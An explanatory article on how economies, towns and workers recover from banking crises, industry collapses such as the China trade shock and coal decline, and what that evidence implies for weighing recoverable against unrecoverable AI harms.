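# How long societies take to recover from economic and technological shocks, and what that means for AI policy

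## What counts as recovery, and what makes a harm unrecoverable?

In economics, recovery is the return of income, output or employment after a shock such as a banking crisis, the loss of a region's main industry, a nuclear accident or a war. Recovery now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI) policy, because governments must decide how much to spend on preventing AI harms that a society could repair and how much on preventing those it could not. Past shocks are the main evidence on how societies recover.

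Opinions differ widely on how to split the effort. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan favor heavy investment in resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over sweeping limits on what AI companies may release. They argue that limits depend on a single point of control and that powerful models spread within months anyway, whereas a better-defended hospital or power grid is safer wherever the attack comes from. They concede that governments have invested little in resilience so far, because it requires many agencies to legislate, fund and cooperate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends preparing responses in advance, on the ground that frontier AI will cause some incidents even with safeguards.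 The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 also gives societal resilience a critical role, according to a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026).

The economist Charles Jones considers a harm that nobody could repair in his paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He values lives as American policymakers do, at about $10 million each, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Jones concludes, as Gilson (2026) reported for Stanford's business school, that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of its GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what an economy produces in a year), or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk. Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions,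 the best figure came out slightly above 8 percent, but in about a third of them it was zero because the risk was negligible or the spending would have achieved nothing.

Kapoor and Narayanan would object to Jones's inputs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are personal judgments, often differing by orders of magnitude, because there is no class of similar past events to base them on. The spread in Jones's own results lends this some support. But resilience also requires that something survives that can recover. How far a government can rely on resilience depends on which harms a society can recover from, and that depends on what counts as recovery.

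### The old peak, the old trend and the people harmed

The simplest test of recovery is whether income or output is back at its level before the shock. Reinhart and Rogoff's *Recovery from Financial Crises* (2014) applies this test to 100 banking crises by counting the years until inflation-adjusted GDP per person regains its previous peak. It uses GDP per person because, when the population is growing, total output can return to its peak while the average person is still poorer than before.

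However, an economy that was growing before the shock would normally have kept growing. By the stricter standard of the old trend, it has recovered only once output reaches the level it would have had without the shock. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledge that their measure does not capture this.

Suppose an economy with output of 100 is growing 2 percent a year when a crisis cuts output to 91 over two years, after which growth resumes at 2 percent. Without the crisis, output would have reached 104 by the end of those two years, so the economy is about 12.5 percent below its trend (91 ÷ 104.04 = 0.875). Output returns to its old peak after another 4.8 years (ln(100/91) ÷ ln(1.02)), about seven years after the crisis began. It never returns to trend, because the trend is also growing 2 percent a year and the gap stays at 12.5 percent. In absolute terms, the gap widens from 13 at the bottom of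 the slump to nearly 19 in year 20.

If growth after the bottom is 4 percent a year instead, the economy passes its old peak after about four and a half years. It gains nearly 2 percent a year on the trend and catches up with it about nine years after the start.

| Years since the start | Old trend | Output, 2% growth after the slump | Output, 4% growth after the slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
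| 2 | 104.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| 4 | 108.2 | 94.7 | 98.4 |
| 7 | 114.9 | 100.5 | 110.7 |
| 9 | 119.5 | 104.5 | 119.7 |

So the economy needs almost seven years of growth at double its usual rate to make up for two bad years. Returning to normal growth looks healthy in the yearly figures but does not close the gap with the earlier trend. If the population rises 1 percent a year, total output in the 2 percent case still passes its old level after about seven years, but output per person takes about fourteen.

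Output that an economy fails to produce during a crisis is lost for good, even if the economy later returns fully to its old trend. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, made this point about the COVID-19 pandemic. In the 4 percent case, if output falls evenly over the first two years, the missing production adds up to about 61 percent of a year's output before the shock.

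Unlike the old peak, the old trend can't be observed. Economists often estimate an economy's "potential" output by smoothing its actual output, so a long slump lowers the estimate. Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, describe this happening in the United States, where the gap between actual and potential output closed because forecasters lowered their estimates of potential, not because actual output caught up. To avoid this, recovery has to be measured against the trend as it would have been estimated before the shock, though that trend can be too high if it includes an unsustainable boom. The Policy Center for the New South holds that above-normal growth generally precedes industrial and financial crises, but Cerra and Saxena find that booms do not typically precede crises and recessions. If Cerra and Saxena are right, the old trend is a fair standard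 in most cases.

Both yardsticks measure totals or averages. The third is whether the individuals hit by the shock regain what they lost. Suppose 100 workers earn 100 each, and ten of them lose their jobs and find new ones that pay 70. The average falls to 97. If everyone's pay then rises 2 percent a year, the average is back above 100 within two years. The ten need about eighteen years to get back to 100, and a worker who was 50 at the time may well have retired by then. The ten never earn as much as they would have in their old jobs. Young workers who take good jobs in growing firms can raise the average further without raising the pay of these ten.

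### Hysteresis and the half-life of a loss

The choice between 2 and 4 percent growth in the worked example reflects an old dispute among economists. In 1964 Milton Friedman compared output to an elastic string lightly glued to the underside of a board and plucked downward at random points. In this analogy, the board is the trend, which recessions do not move. The string always returns to the board, and a deeper pluck leads to a bigger rebound.

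The rival idea is hysteresis, in which a temporary shock has a lasting effect on the level of output or employment. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, reviews several ways this could happen. Firms that cut research during a slump add less to the stock of knowledge on which later growth builds. People who are out of work don't learn by doing. James Tobin warned in 1980 that a decade of slack labor markets would deprive young workers of experience and do damage that later training could not undo. When normal growth resumes, it starts from a lower base, as in the 2 percent case. Some models instead predict that output ends up higher than it would have been, because a recession can free people for research or drive weak firms out of business. Which effect dominates is an empirical question. If the lasting damage dominates, governments have a much stronger reason to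 fight a downturn early.

Some losses fade slowly, which puts them between a full rebound and a permanent loss. The easiest way to express how fast they fade is the half-life, the time it takes for half of the remaining gap to close. A gap of 12.5 percent with a half-life of five years shrinks to about 6 percent after five years and about 3 percent after ten. If a fraction *r* of the gap carries over from each year to the next, the half-life in years is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*r*). The half-life is 6.6 years when *r* is 0.9 and 69 years when *r* is 0.99, and the gap never shrinks when *r* is 1.

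Economists have tried for decades to establish whether shocks to output persist in this last sense or fade very slowly. As Cerra and colleagues recount, the available data cannot clearly separate the two, because the records are too short to reliably distinguish a value just below 1 from 1. Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch suggested in 1989 that output might take decades to return to its trend, which made them doubt the common practice of forecasting a return within two to five years. So when an economist describes a loss of output as permanent, it is usually safer to take this to mean that the loss remained at the end of the data.

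### Harms a society can and cannot come back from

A permanent loss can be a partially recoverable harm, meaning that society functions and grows again but some people, places or output never get back to where they were or would have been. The economy stuck 12.5 percent below its old trend is an example, because it still grows and after seven years produces more than it ever did. An unrecoverable harm permanently removes a society's ability to recover. Extinction is the clearest case, and a lasting loss of human control over the future is another. A society that keeps its people, its knowledge and its power to change course can still repair some of the damage. It also keeps what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

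Whether a harm is reversible also depends on whose loss one counts. A death is irreversible for the person who dies, even if the population returns to its old size within a few years. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early classification of risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by whether the harm is "endurable" or "terminal" for the group in question. He notes that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a fatal car crash is terminal only for those in the car. The same event can be endurable for one group and terminal for another. Bostrom counts a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade as endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover, but possibly terminal for the groups it persecuted.

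What counts as recovery also affects how AI harms are ranked. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) describes how far each of eleven types of harm can be reversed. It treats most financial harm as recoverable through compensation, jobs or aid, and loss of life as irreversible. This is reasonable for individuals, with the paper's own qualifications that exclusion from the economy can prolong a financial loss and stigma can outlast a person's vindication. The ranking can be different for a whole society. A country can recover from an accident that kills a hundred people, while a financial harm that shuts one generation out of work may reduce output for decades.

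The most extreme harm is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, names two forms besides extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and an inescapable dystopia. New dark ages would not qualify, however terrible, if they ended. Nor would a loss of some but not most of humanity's potential, as Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out. The term is therefore much narrower than "global catastrophe."

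Whether a harm is recoverable is hardest to judge when people survive it. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) remarks that one might expect survivors to rebuild civilization even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not. Luisa Rodriguez, in a rough draft that she warns is probably wrong in places, estimated how long rebuilding would take if survivors fell back to hunting and gathering. Her optimistic range was 100 to 3,700 years and her pessimistic one 1,000 to 33,000. These are guesses based on a single industrial revolution, but they show that calling a collapse "recoverable" means little without an estimate of how long recovery would take. A collapse that lasted a thousand years would not be an existential catastrophe, but the forty generations who lived through it would see no practical difference.

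People living through a catastrophe could not be sure whether their society would recover. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a totalitarian regime that uses AI to take over the world and looks almost certain to last. Someone writing shortly afterwards would call it an existential catastrophe, but the regime might still fall. If the term depends on what happens later, nobody can apply it with certainty at the time. Greaves leans toward a definition based on expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. An event would count if it drastically lowered that value when it happened. This definition is closer to what governments need, because they have to decide before anyone can know whether the harm would be permanent.

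## How long do economies take to recover from financial crises?

In a systemic banking crisis, bank runs, unpaid loans and bank failures spread until the government has to prop up much of the banking system. Reinhart and Rogoff studied 100 such crises between 1857 and 2013, 63 in advanced economies and 37 in emerging ones. On average, income per person fell by 11.5 percent and took 8.3 years to return to its previous peak. A few very severe crises raise these averages. The median fall was 8.8 percent, and the median recovery took 6.5 years.

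### The way back to the old peak

Recovery times vary widely around these averages. In the full list that Reinhart and Rogoff published with the paper, income per person was back at its peak within five years in 42 of the 100 cases, including two where it never fell. It took more than ten years in 27 cases and more than twenty in seven. Where income fell, recovery took from two years, as in Britain after 1866, to 31 years in India after 1929.

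How far income fell is only a rough guide to how long the recovery took. India's long slump began with a fall of just 8.2 percent. Sweden's income fell 9.4 percent in its 1922 crisis and recovered in three years. Chile had the deepest fall, 46.6 percent after 1926, yet recovered in only about half the time India took. Recovery time depended heavily on how fast the economy grew after income hit bottom and on whether another shock followed. Income fell a second time before regaining its peak in 45 percent of the cases, and in about two-thirds of the 35 worst crises.

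Some of these later shocks had nothing to do with banks. Spain's 26-year recovery from its 1931 crisis included a civil war, and the Second World War immediately followed the Dutch crisis of 1939. Many countries also had a currency crash or defaulted on their government debt at the same time as their banks failed. The 8.3 years measure how long countries took to recover after a banking crisis began, so we can't tell from that figure how much of the time was due to the banks.

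After 1929, income per person in the United States fell by 28.6 percent in four years and took ten years to regain its peak. The recovery broke off in 1937, and Reinhart and Rogoff treat the slump of 1938 as part of the same crisis because income was still below its 1929 level. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which dates American recessions, counts it as a separate recession. After 2007, income per person fell by 4.8 percent and took six years to recover, compared with averages of about 9 percent and 6.7 years for nine major American crises.

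Both recoveries look much worse when measured against the old trend. If income per person would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, it was still about 18 percent below trend when it regained its 1929 peak, and about 11 percent below when it regained its 2007 peak. Output grew very fast in the 1940s, but as Cerra and colleagues point out, economists mostly credit that to military spending in the Second World War, so nobody can say whether the economy would have returned to trend by itself.

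The European figures for 2008 are less certain. When Reinhart and Rogoff published in January 2014, only Germany and the United States had regained their peaks, out of twelve countries with systemic crises in 2007 and 2008. For the others they used International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts, which ran to 2018, and assumed a recovery in 2019 if the forecasts showed none by then. The 12 years they list for Greece and Italy are therefore an assumption. They noted that IMF forecasts had a reputation for optimism. In *Fiscal Space and the Aftermath of Financial Crises*, the Berkeley economists Romer and Romer (2019) found that Greece and Italy still had some financial distress at the end of 2017.

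Ireland is also listed at 12 years, but its GDP jumped by more than 20 percent in early 2015, largely because companies moved their intellectual property there, as Romer and Romer note. The jump more than reversed the earlier fall of 12.9 percent. Measured by GDP, Ireland recovered years earlier than assumed, though moving intellectual property there does not by itself make Irish households richer.

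The list also shows France after 2008 with a fall of zero and a recovery of nine years, which cannot both be right. These problems don't change the overall picture much, because without the twelve recent crises the mean recovery is still 8.1 years and the median is 6.

### Why output can stay below its old trend

After a financial crisis, a country's output can regain its old peak in eight years and still never catch up with its old trend. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found that output usually does not return to its old trend. Across 190 countries, they estimated a lasting output loss of about 5 percent after a balance-of-payments crisis (in which a country runs short of the foreign currency it needs for imports and debts), about 10 percent after a banking crisis, and about 15 percent when the two happened together. Growth only returned to its usual rate, so an economy that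 normally grows by 2 percent a year and loses 10 percent of its output stays a little over five years behind its old trend.

They found a partial rebound after civil wars but no significant one after financial crises. With data through 2012, they extended the result to ordinary recessions, including those that began with a shock from abroad or a small policy mistake. If they are right, a mild recession costs far more than the output lost while it lasts. They also use the result to explain why many poor countries have not caught up with rich ones, although standard growth theory predicted they would. Poor countries have deeper and more frequent recessions and lose some ground in each.

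Low output after a recession does not prove that the recession caused it. A slowdown in new technology, for instance, could both set off a recession and hold back growth for years. Olivier Blanchard, Eugenio Cerutti and Lawrence Summers tried to avoid this problem by studying recessions that followed a central bank's deliberate decision to bring down inflation. Cerra, Hakamada and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Hysteresis Effects in Times of Crises*, report that output stayed permanently lower after about two-thirds of these recessions. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, since the central bank chose to slow the economy. It isn't conclusive, because whatever pushed inflation up, such as an oil shock, may also have held growth back.

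The same 2025 paper has the most detailed account of what lies behind the lost output. It covers 193 countries between 1960 and 2019 and puts the lasting loss of output after a banking crisis at 7.5 percent, with losses of 12 percent in advanced economies and 7 percent in emerging ones. Credit to households and firms ended up 23 percent below its trend, and investment 20 percent below. Spending on research and development fell by 10 percent, and productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labor and capital, fell by 5 percent.

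Lost investment seems to matter most. Since investment makes up about a fifth of GDP, a 20 percent fall in investment directly lowers GDP by roughly 4 percent, more than half of the total loss. It may also reduce productivity over time, because firms get much of their new technology by buying new machines, and firms that cannot borrow keep their old equipment. In a comparison of countries after 2008, a 1 percent fall in investment was associated with about 0.4 percent lower productivity some seven years later.

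The evidence for lost innovation is weaker. Research spending fell clearly after banking crises but barely changed after currency crises or large recessions without a banking crisis. The link between research spending and later productivity also weakened in some tests that allowed for uncertainty and gloomier growth forecasts.

The clearest evidence of lost skills comes from local data. Cerra and colleagues describe a study by Danny Yagan that compared places across the United States after the 2007–2009 recession. For each extra percentage point of local unemployment during the recession, the share of working-age people with jobs fell by more than 0.3 percentage points. Yagan thought this was most likely because workers had lost skills and local demand for labor had stayed weak.

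Europe's unemployment after the 1970s is a reason to be careful about calling losses permanent. It rose in that decade's crises and stayed high long after they ended, which led Blanchard and Summers in 1986 to bring the term hysteresis into the study of recessions. In later years it fell a long way, so a loss that had looked permanent after ten years turned out to be very slow to fade.

The aftermath of the 2008 crisis is the largest and most disputed test case. Laurence Ball compared later estimates of what 23 economies could produce with the path forecasters had expected in 2007, and found an average loss of 8.4 percent of potential output. John Fernald and colleagues replied that US productivity growth had already slowed before the crisis, so the crisis caused less of the US loss. Cerra and colleagues answer that a productivity slowdown alone does not explain what happened in many other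 advanced economies.

Here too, the estimated losses depend on the choice of trend. The 2025 paper measures losses after 2008 against a trend extended from 2000 to 2008, which were boom years in many countries. Against that trend, 90 percent of the countries with a banking crisis were below trend from 2015 to 2017, but so were 65 percent of those without one. Part of the shortfall was therefore due to a weaker world economy or a trend that was too high.

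### Why the estimates disagree

Cerra and Saxena estimated an equation for how a crisis changes growth from one year to the next, then ran it forward to see where output ended up. Small errors in the equation add up along the way, and Adam Elbourne and Bert Smid showed in 2009 that slight changes to the equation altered the result substantially. Xiaoming Cai and Wouter den Haan objected that many ordinary changes in output do last, so a model that assumes every shock fades at the same rate will predict lasting damage from a banking crisis even if the damage is temporary.

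Teulings and Zubanov (2010), in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, dealt with both problems by separately estimating output in each of the ten years after a crisis and comparing it with what they would expect from the country's earlier output. They found that this method has a bias of its own, which makes the losses look too small. Suppose a country has no crisis in 1985 but has a banking crisis in 1990. A comparison that runs from 1985 to 1995 counts as one without a crisis, although the crisis has lowered output in 1995. This makes the cases without a crisis look worse than they should and narrows the gap between them and the crisis cases. The problem occurs more often over longer periods.

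Their remedy was to include the later crises in the equation as well. They used data on 99 countries from 1974 to 2001, with 89 banking crises. In one version that allowed for lasting differences between countries, output ten years after a crisis was 0.7 percent below where it would have been without one. With the correction, the loss was 8.5 percent. Their preferred version put it at about 9 percent, though its margin of error was wide enough to include a full recovery. They also checked whether the losses merely undid an earlier boom and found that output in the three years before a crisis was not significantly above normal. Teulings and Zubanov had set out to fix Cerra and Saxena's method, but their results supported Cerra and Saxena's conclusion.

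The strongest doubts come from work on rich countries. Romer and Romer (2017), in *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, suspected that the usual lists of crises were unreliable, because experts often compile them in hindsight and may look harder for a crisis when they know that a bad recession followed. The lists also tend to treat every crisis as equally severe. The Romers instead read the reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, published twice a year on each of 24 members from 1967 to 2012. They scored financial distress from 0 to 15 based on what the OECD's analysts wrote at the time about banks and lending. A score of 7 is roughly what the IMF would call a systemic crisis.

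Romer and Romer estimate that output fell by about 6 percent at its worst after a crisis of that size, a decline they call moderate. The estimate dropped to 4 percent when they allowed for output always varying more in some countries than in others, and leaving out Greece lowered the average by more than a percentage point. An earlier version of the research, *New Evidence on the Impact of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, stopped in 2007 and described the losses as "often temporary." When Romer and Romer included the 2008 crisis, they called the losses persistent.

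The Romers' new crisis dates explain little of the gap between their estimates and those of other economists. When they used the older lists of crises for the same countries and years, they got a similar average. The choice of countries and years mattered more. In 2019 the Romers added six countries, including Mexico, Poland and South Korea, and extended the data to 2017. The average fall in output shrank to just over 4 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the original 24 countries over the same period. Output recovered fully within five years in the eight poorer OECD countries, but not at all in the richer ones. Teulings and Zubanov found the opposite pattern, with the heaviest losses in Africa, so results for countries like Mexico and Poland are not a guide to much poorer ones like the Central African Republic.

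Differences in method account for much of the rest. Bank distress and falling output cause each other, so economists have to decide how to treat a fall in output that comes in the same half-year as the distress. The Romers counted it as part of the aftermath, so they regard their estimate as an upper limit on what the distress caused. When they left it out, their estimate of the fall in output was only about 2 percent.

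| Study | Countries and years | What it measures | Result for banking crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and Rogoff | 100 crises, 1857–2013 | Years until income per person regains its old peak | 8.3 years on average, median 6.5 |
| Cerra and Saxena | 190 countries | Lasting loss of output against trend | About 10% |
| Teulings and Zubanov | 99 countries, 1974–2001 | Loss of output ten years after a crisis | About 9% |
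| Romer and Romer, 2017 | 24 OECD countries, 1967–2012 | Largest fall in output after a crisis | About 6% |
| Romer and Romer, 2019 | 30 OECD countries, 1980–2017 | Largest fall in output after a crisis | Just over 4% |
| Cerra and colleagues, 2025 | 193 countries, 1960–2019 | Lasting loss of output against trend | 7.5% |

All the studies in the table find that output is well below its expected path for several years after a typical crisis, and they differ mainly on whether the gap is nearer 4 percent or 10. The gap varies much more from one crisis to another than from one study to another. Norway's output fell little below its expected path after its banking crisis of the early 1990s, while Japan's fell far below after its crisis later in that decade. According to the Romers, differences in how severe the financial distress was and how long it lasted explain between a third and a half of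 this variation.

### Room to respond

Much of the remaining variation is correlated with what a government was able to do when the crisis began. Romer and Romer (2017), in *Why Some Times Are Different*, call this policy space. A country has monetary space if its central bank's interest rate is above zero, leaving room to cut, and fiscal space if government debt is fairly low relative to GDP. After a crisis, countries with both lost less than 1 percent of output, while countries with neither lost almost 10 percent.

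The later OECD data show the same pattern for debt alone. Romer and Romer compared a country whose debt was about 25 percent of GDP before the crisis with one at about 95 percent. Output fell by less than 1 percent in the low-debt country and by about 7 percent in the high-debt one. The low-debt government typically loosened its budget by 2 to 3 percent of GDP, through tax cuts, spending or bank rescues, while the high-debt government tightened by more than 3 percent during the slump.

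There are good reasons to think that policy space is part of the cause. The Romers used the debt ratio from the year before, so the distress could not have produced it directly, and debt mostly reflects long habits. Greece and Italy have run deficits for decades, while Germany and South Korea have usually balanced their budgets. The size of the effect is plausible too. The two budget responses differed by 5 to 6 percent of GDP. Studies that compare regions typically find that an extra dollar of government spending raises output by about $1.50, which would imply a difference in output of 7.5 to 9 percent. The Romers found a gap of a little over 6 percent between the two countries, so budget policy alone could account for all of it.

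But a country that keeps its debt low may also supervise its banks well or have better growth prospects, and either could soften a crisis whatever the government did next. A deep slump reduces tax revenue and frightens lenders, so it may have caused some of the budget cuts. The evidence is also thinner than the number of countries suggests, because 14 of the Romers' 22 episodes of severe distress began between 2007 and 2009. Seven of those 14 were in countries that used the euro and could not set their own interest rates or devalue. Leaving Greece out weakened the results somewhat but did not overturn them.

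High debt did not always force a government into austerity. The Romers read four years of country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, for each of the 22 episodes. Trouble borrowing did force Spain and Italy into austerity after 2008, but Britain and Austria adopted it mainly because their leaders thought it was right. In roughly half the cases of austerity, policymakers' ideas mattered more than pressure from lenders. South Korea chose austerity despite having little debt in 1997, while the United States spent heavily despite having fairly high debt in 2007. Statistical tests also suggested that pressure from lenders was not the whole explanation, since high-debt countries still responded less generously after the Romers accounted for interest rates, credit ratings and international bailouts.

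If high-debt countries lost output partly because they chose austerity, some of the loss was avoidable even for them. NBER's *In a Financial Crisis, Room to Maneuver Is Worth a Lot* (2017) draws the more familiar lesson that governments should pay down debt in good years, and that central banks might aim for slightly higher inflation to leave more room for later interest rate cuts. Both are reasonable insurance against the next crisis, whether it starts in housing or with the end of the AI investment boom. Reinhart and Rogoff wanted rich countries that were already deep in debt to consider remedies they usually leave to poorer ones, such as restructuring the debt or accepting higher inflation.

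Policy space probably reduces the damage, but the gap between 1 and 10 percent likely overstates how much a particular country would gain from having more of it. Countries that had policy space to begin with also had other advantages, which must explain some of the gap, and policy space doesn't help a government that decides not to use it.

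## How long do towns and their workers take to recover when a main industry collapses?

The collapse of an industry does most of its damage in the few places that depended on it and can leave national income almost unchanged, whereas a banking crisis lowers incomes across a whole country. The best-studied case is the China trade shock, the surge of cheap Chinese goods into the United States and other rich countries after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates that the shock eliminated 1.5 to 2 million American factory jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of all the factory jobs lost in those years. The loss was small for a country with more than 120 million jobs, but much of it fell on towns that made textiles, furniture or home electronics. Few workers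 there found jobs in other industries or other cities, though economists had expected them to.

### Measuring exposure to Chinese imports

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) compares commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. A zone's exposure to Chinese imports depends on what its workers were making in 2000. For each industry, the economists divide the growth in American imports from China between 2000 and 2007 by the size of the American market for that industry's goods in 1991. They then average the results across all industries, weighting each industry by its share of the zone's jobs.

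Suppose furniture makers employ 10 percent of the workers in one zone, and imports of Chinese furniture grow by an amount equal to 30 percent of the American furniture market. Furniture then adds 3 percentage points to the zone's exposure. In another zone, cement makers employ 10 percent of the workers, and imports of Chinese cement do not grow, so cement adds nothing. The two zones are equally industrial, but only the furniture zone faces new competition.

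Simply comparing import growth with changes in local jobs could mislead, because imports also grow for reasons unrelated to China. If badly run American furniture makers lose customers, Chinese goods may fill the gap, and imports will look like the cause of job losses that would have happened anyway. If Americans buy more furniture overall, imports and local jobs may rise together, which hides the damage from imports. To avoid these problems, Autor and colleagues use only the part of import growth predicted by China's sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. Bad management in North Carolina would not make Germans buy more Chinese furniture. They also adjust for the share of local jobs in manufacturing, so in effect they compare zones that are equally industrial but make different things.

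This works if Chinese industries became more productive for reasons unconnected to conditions in American towns. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018) adds that the gains must be spread over many industries, with no single one mattering much to the average zone. The data cover 397 industries, which helps. The design would fail if demand in all rich countries shifted toward the same goods at the same time, or if another shock hit the same industries. The zones most exposed to automation, the most obvious such shock, were mostly not the ones most exposed to Chinese imports. In the large majority of tests, exposure to Chinese imports was also not associated with job losses from before the shock. The case for a causal reading is therefore good.

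The method measures only how much worse the more exposed zones did than the less exposed ones, so it misses anything that affected all of them alike, such as cheaper goods. It uses the less exposed zones to estimate what would have happened without the shock, which means a zone that catches up with them counts as having recovered to its old trend.

### Jobs came back, mostly for other people

In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) followed the areas exposed to Chinese imports until 2019, nine years after the import surge leveled off, and found no recovery in employment rates. The shock had lowered the share of working-age people with a factory job by 1.54 percentage points. The share with any job had fallen by 86 percent of that amount, so other work had replaced few of the lost factory jobs.

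The damage was worst in places with few college graduates and a narrow range of industries. Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed zones in the country. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age people around Hickory had a factory job and 16 percent had a degree, compared with 17 percent and 34 percent around Raleigh. In zones with more graduates, employment rates held up and eventually rose, though more because people moved away than because jobs grew faster.

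Employment rates cannot show whether the people who lost out later found work. For a 2025 study, Autor and colleagues followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019 using linked payroll, tax and census records from 43 states. They report results for each extra standard deviation of exposure in a zone. A standard deviation measures how far a typical zone lies from the average.

| Effect of one standard deviation more exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
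|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs (% of working-age population in 2000) | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs (% of working-age population in 2000) | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs (% of working-age population in 2000) | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Factories employed 10.6 percent of working-age adults in 2000, so a loss of 1.4 points is about one factory job in seven. Those jobs never returned. By 2013, the exposed zones had gained as many other jobs as they had lost in factories, as Autor and colleagues point out in their 2025 essay, and from then on they added jobs faster than the rest of the country. Yet their employment rate was still about 1 point lower in 2019, though the margin of error is wide enough to include a full recovery.

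Jobs can grow while the employment rate falls if the population grows faster. In a zone with 100,000 working-age adults and 75,000 jobs, adding 2,100 jobs while the adult population grows by 4 percent lowers the rate from 75 to about 74 percent. The 2025 study found population growth of 3 to 5 percent in the exposed zones, depending on how it adjusted for earlier trends. The 2021 study, which adjusted for more differences between places, including their share of immigrants, found no such growth. Some of the new jobs may therefore have come with population growth that had other causes. Both studies estimated that the employment rate in 2019 was lower than it would have been without the shock, so that finding looks firmer than the recovery in the number of jobs.

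The new jobs also paid less. More than 80 percent of the lost factory jobs were in the middle or top third of the national pay scale. By 2019, 62 percent of the net gain in jobs was in the bottom third and 6 percent was in the top third. More than half of the job growth was in health care and education, and much of the rest was in shops and restaurants.

Most of the people who took these jobs had not worked in the factories. They were mainly people who had been under 18 in 2000 and immigrants taking their first American job. Women, college graduates and US-born Hispanic workers gained the most. Former factory workers who moved into other local jobs accounted for 6 percent of the growth in those jobs and 14 percent of the fall in factory employment. Almost all the net losses fell on US-born white and Black workers without a college degree. Black workers held only 9 percent of factory jobs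 in 2000, but those without a degree bore nearly as large a share of the net losses as white workers without one.

About 56 percent of the decline came from young people who would otherwise have taken factory jobs. Plants shrank largely because they stopped replacing people who retired, so "one worker in seven" does not mean that factories laid off that share of their workers.

Among people who already worked in factories in 2000, employment was about 1 point lower in 2010 for each standard deviation of exposure. By 2019 most of that gap had closed, but their pay was still below that of similar workers in less exposed places. Workers from the top third of the pay scale had essentially caught up by 2019, while those from the bottom third were much less likely to have a job, and those in the middle were more likely to have dropped into the bottom third.

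Even this may be too favorable, because the study excludes people once they turn 65, so its 2019 figures cover only workers who were 45 or younger in 2000. A machinist who lost a job in 2003 at age 55 would have left the count in 2013, the year the number of local jobs recovered.

Exposed workers also became less likely to take a job in another zone, the opposite of what most models of trade assume. The economists suggest that family ties and a lack of savings make moving hard, that falling house prices make it cheaper to stay and harder to sell, and that similar towns elsewhere were often losing jobs at the same time. They suspect that newcomers arrived partly because rents were low and commercial buildings stood empty. They also suspect that newcomers found work caring for older residents, including retired workers from the old industry, and that Social Security pensions and Medicare, the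 public health insurance for the elderly, helped pay for those jobs.

### Coal regions since the 1980s

Areas that lost coal mining jobs also recovered slowly, as areas hurt by trade with China did. New production technology and changes in energy demand cut employment in American coal mines from about 264,000 in 1979 to 80,000 in 2000. Autor and colleagues studied this decline with a similar method in their 2021 paper. They found that in 2006, 26 years after the decline began, the employment rate in the hardest-hit 5 percent of zones was still at least 0.3 points further below its 1980 path than in a typical zone. By 2019 the estimate was still negative but no longer precise enough to rule out a full recovery. Pay per worker was still clearly lower in 2019, by about 0.9 percent in a hard-hit zone.

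These effects are much smaller than those of Chinese imports, partly because few zones had many miners to begin with. A commuting zone also covers several counties, so its average can hide a mining town that has lost most of its jobs. People were slow to leave, and the population did not clearly fall until about 25 years after the decline began. By then a miner who was 40 in 1980 had reached retirement age, so much of the adjustment happened after the affected workers' careers had ended.

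### Did service jobs make up for the losses?

*The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) disputes how many jobs the average place lost to Chinese competition. It uses confidential census records on almost every private workplace outside farming from 1997 to 2007. It finds that Chinese competition reduced factory jobs by about 0.55 percent a year but raised service jobs by about 0.40 percent a year. Services employ more than three times as many people, so the gain was large enough to offset the loss.

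About 40 percent of the factory jobs lost to Chinese competition were in plants that stayed open but switched from mainly making goods to work such as research, management or wholesale trade. A company might send its production to China and keep its designers. These switches happened almost entirely in areas with many college graduates, including much of the West Coast and many large cities. Those areas had a sizable net gain in jobs. In areas with few graduates and many factories, including much of the South and Midwest, new service jobs barely made up for the lost factory jobs.

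The disagreement comes largely from measurement. Bloom and colleagues classify workplaces using newer industry codes, compare imports with market size instead of the number of workers, and start in 1997 instead of 2000. They think these choices are natural given the data, but concede that the alternatives are not necessarily wrong. The 2021 and 2025 studies of exposed zones also compare imports with market size, so that choice cannot explain why their results differ from those of Bloom and colleagues.

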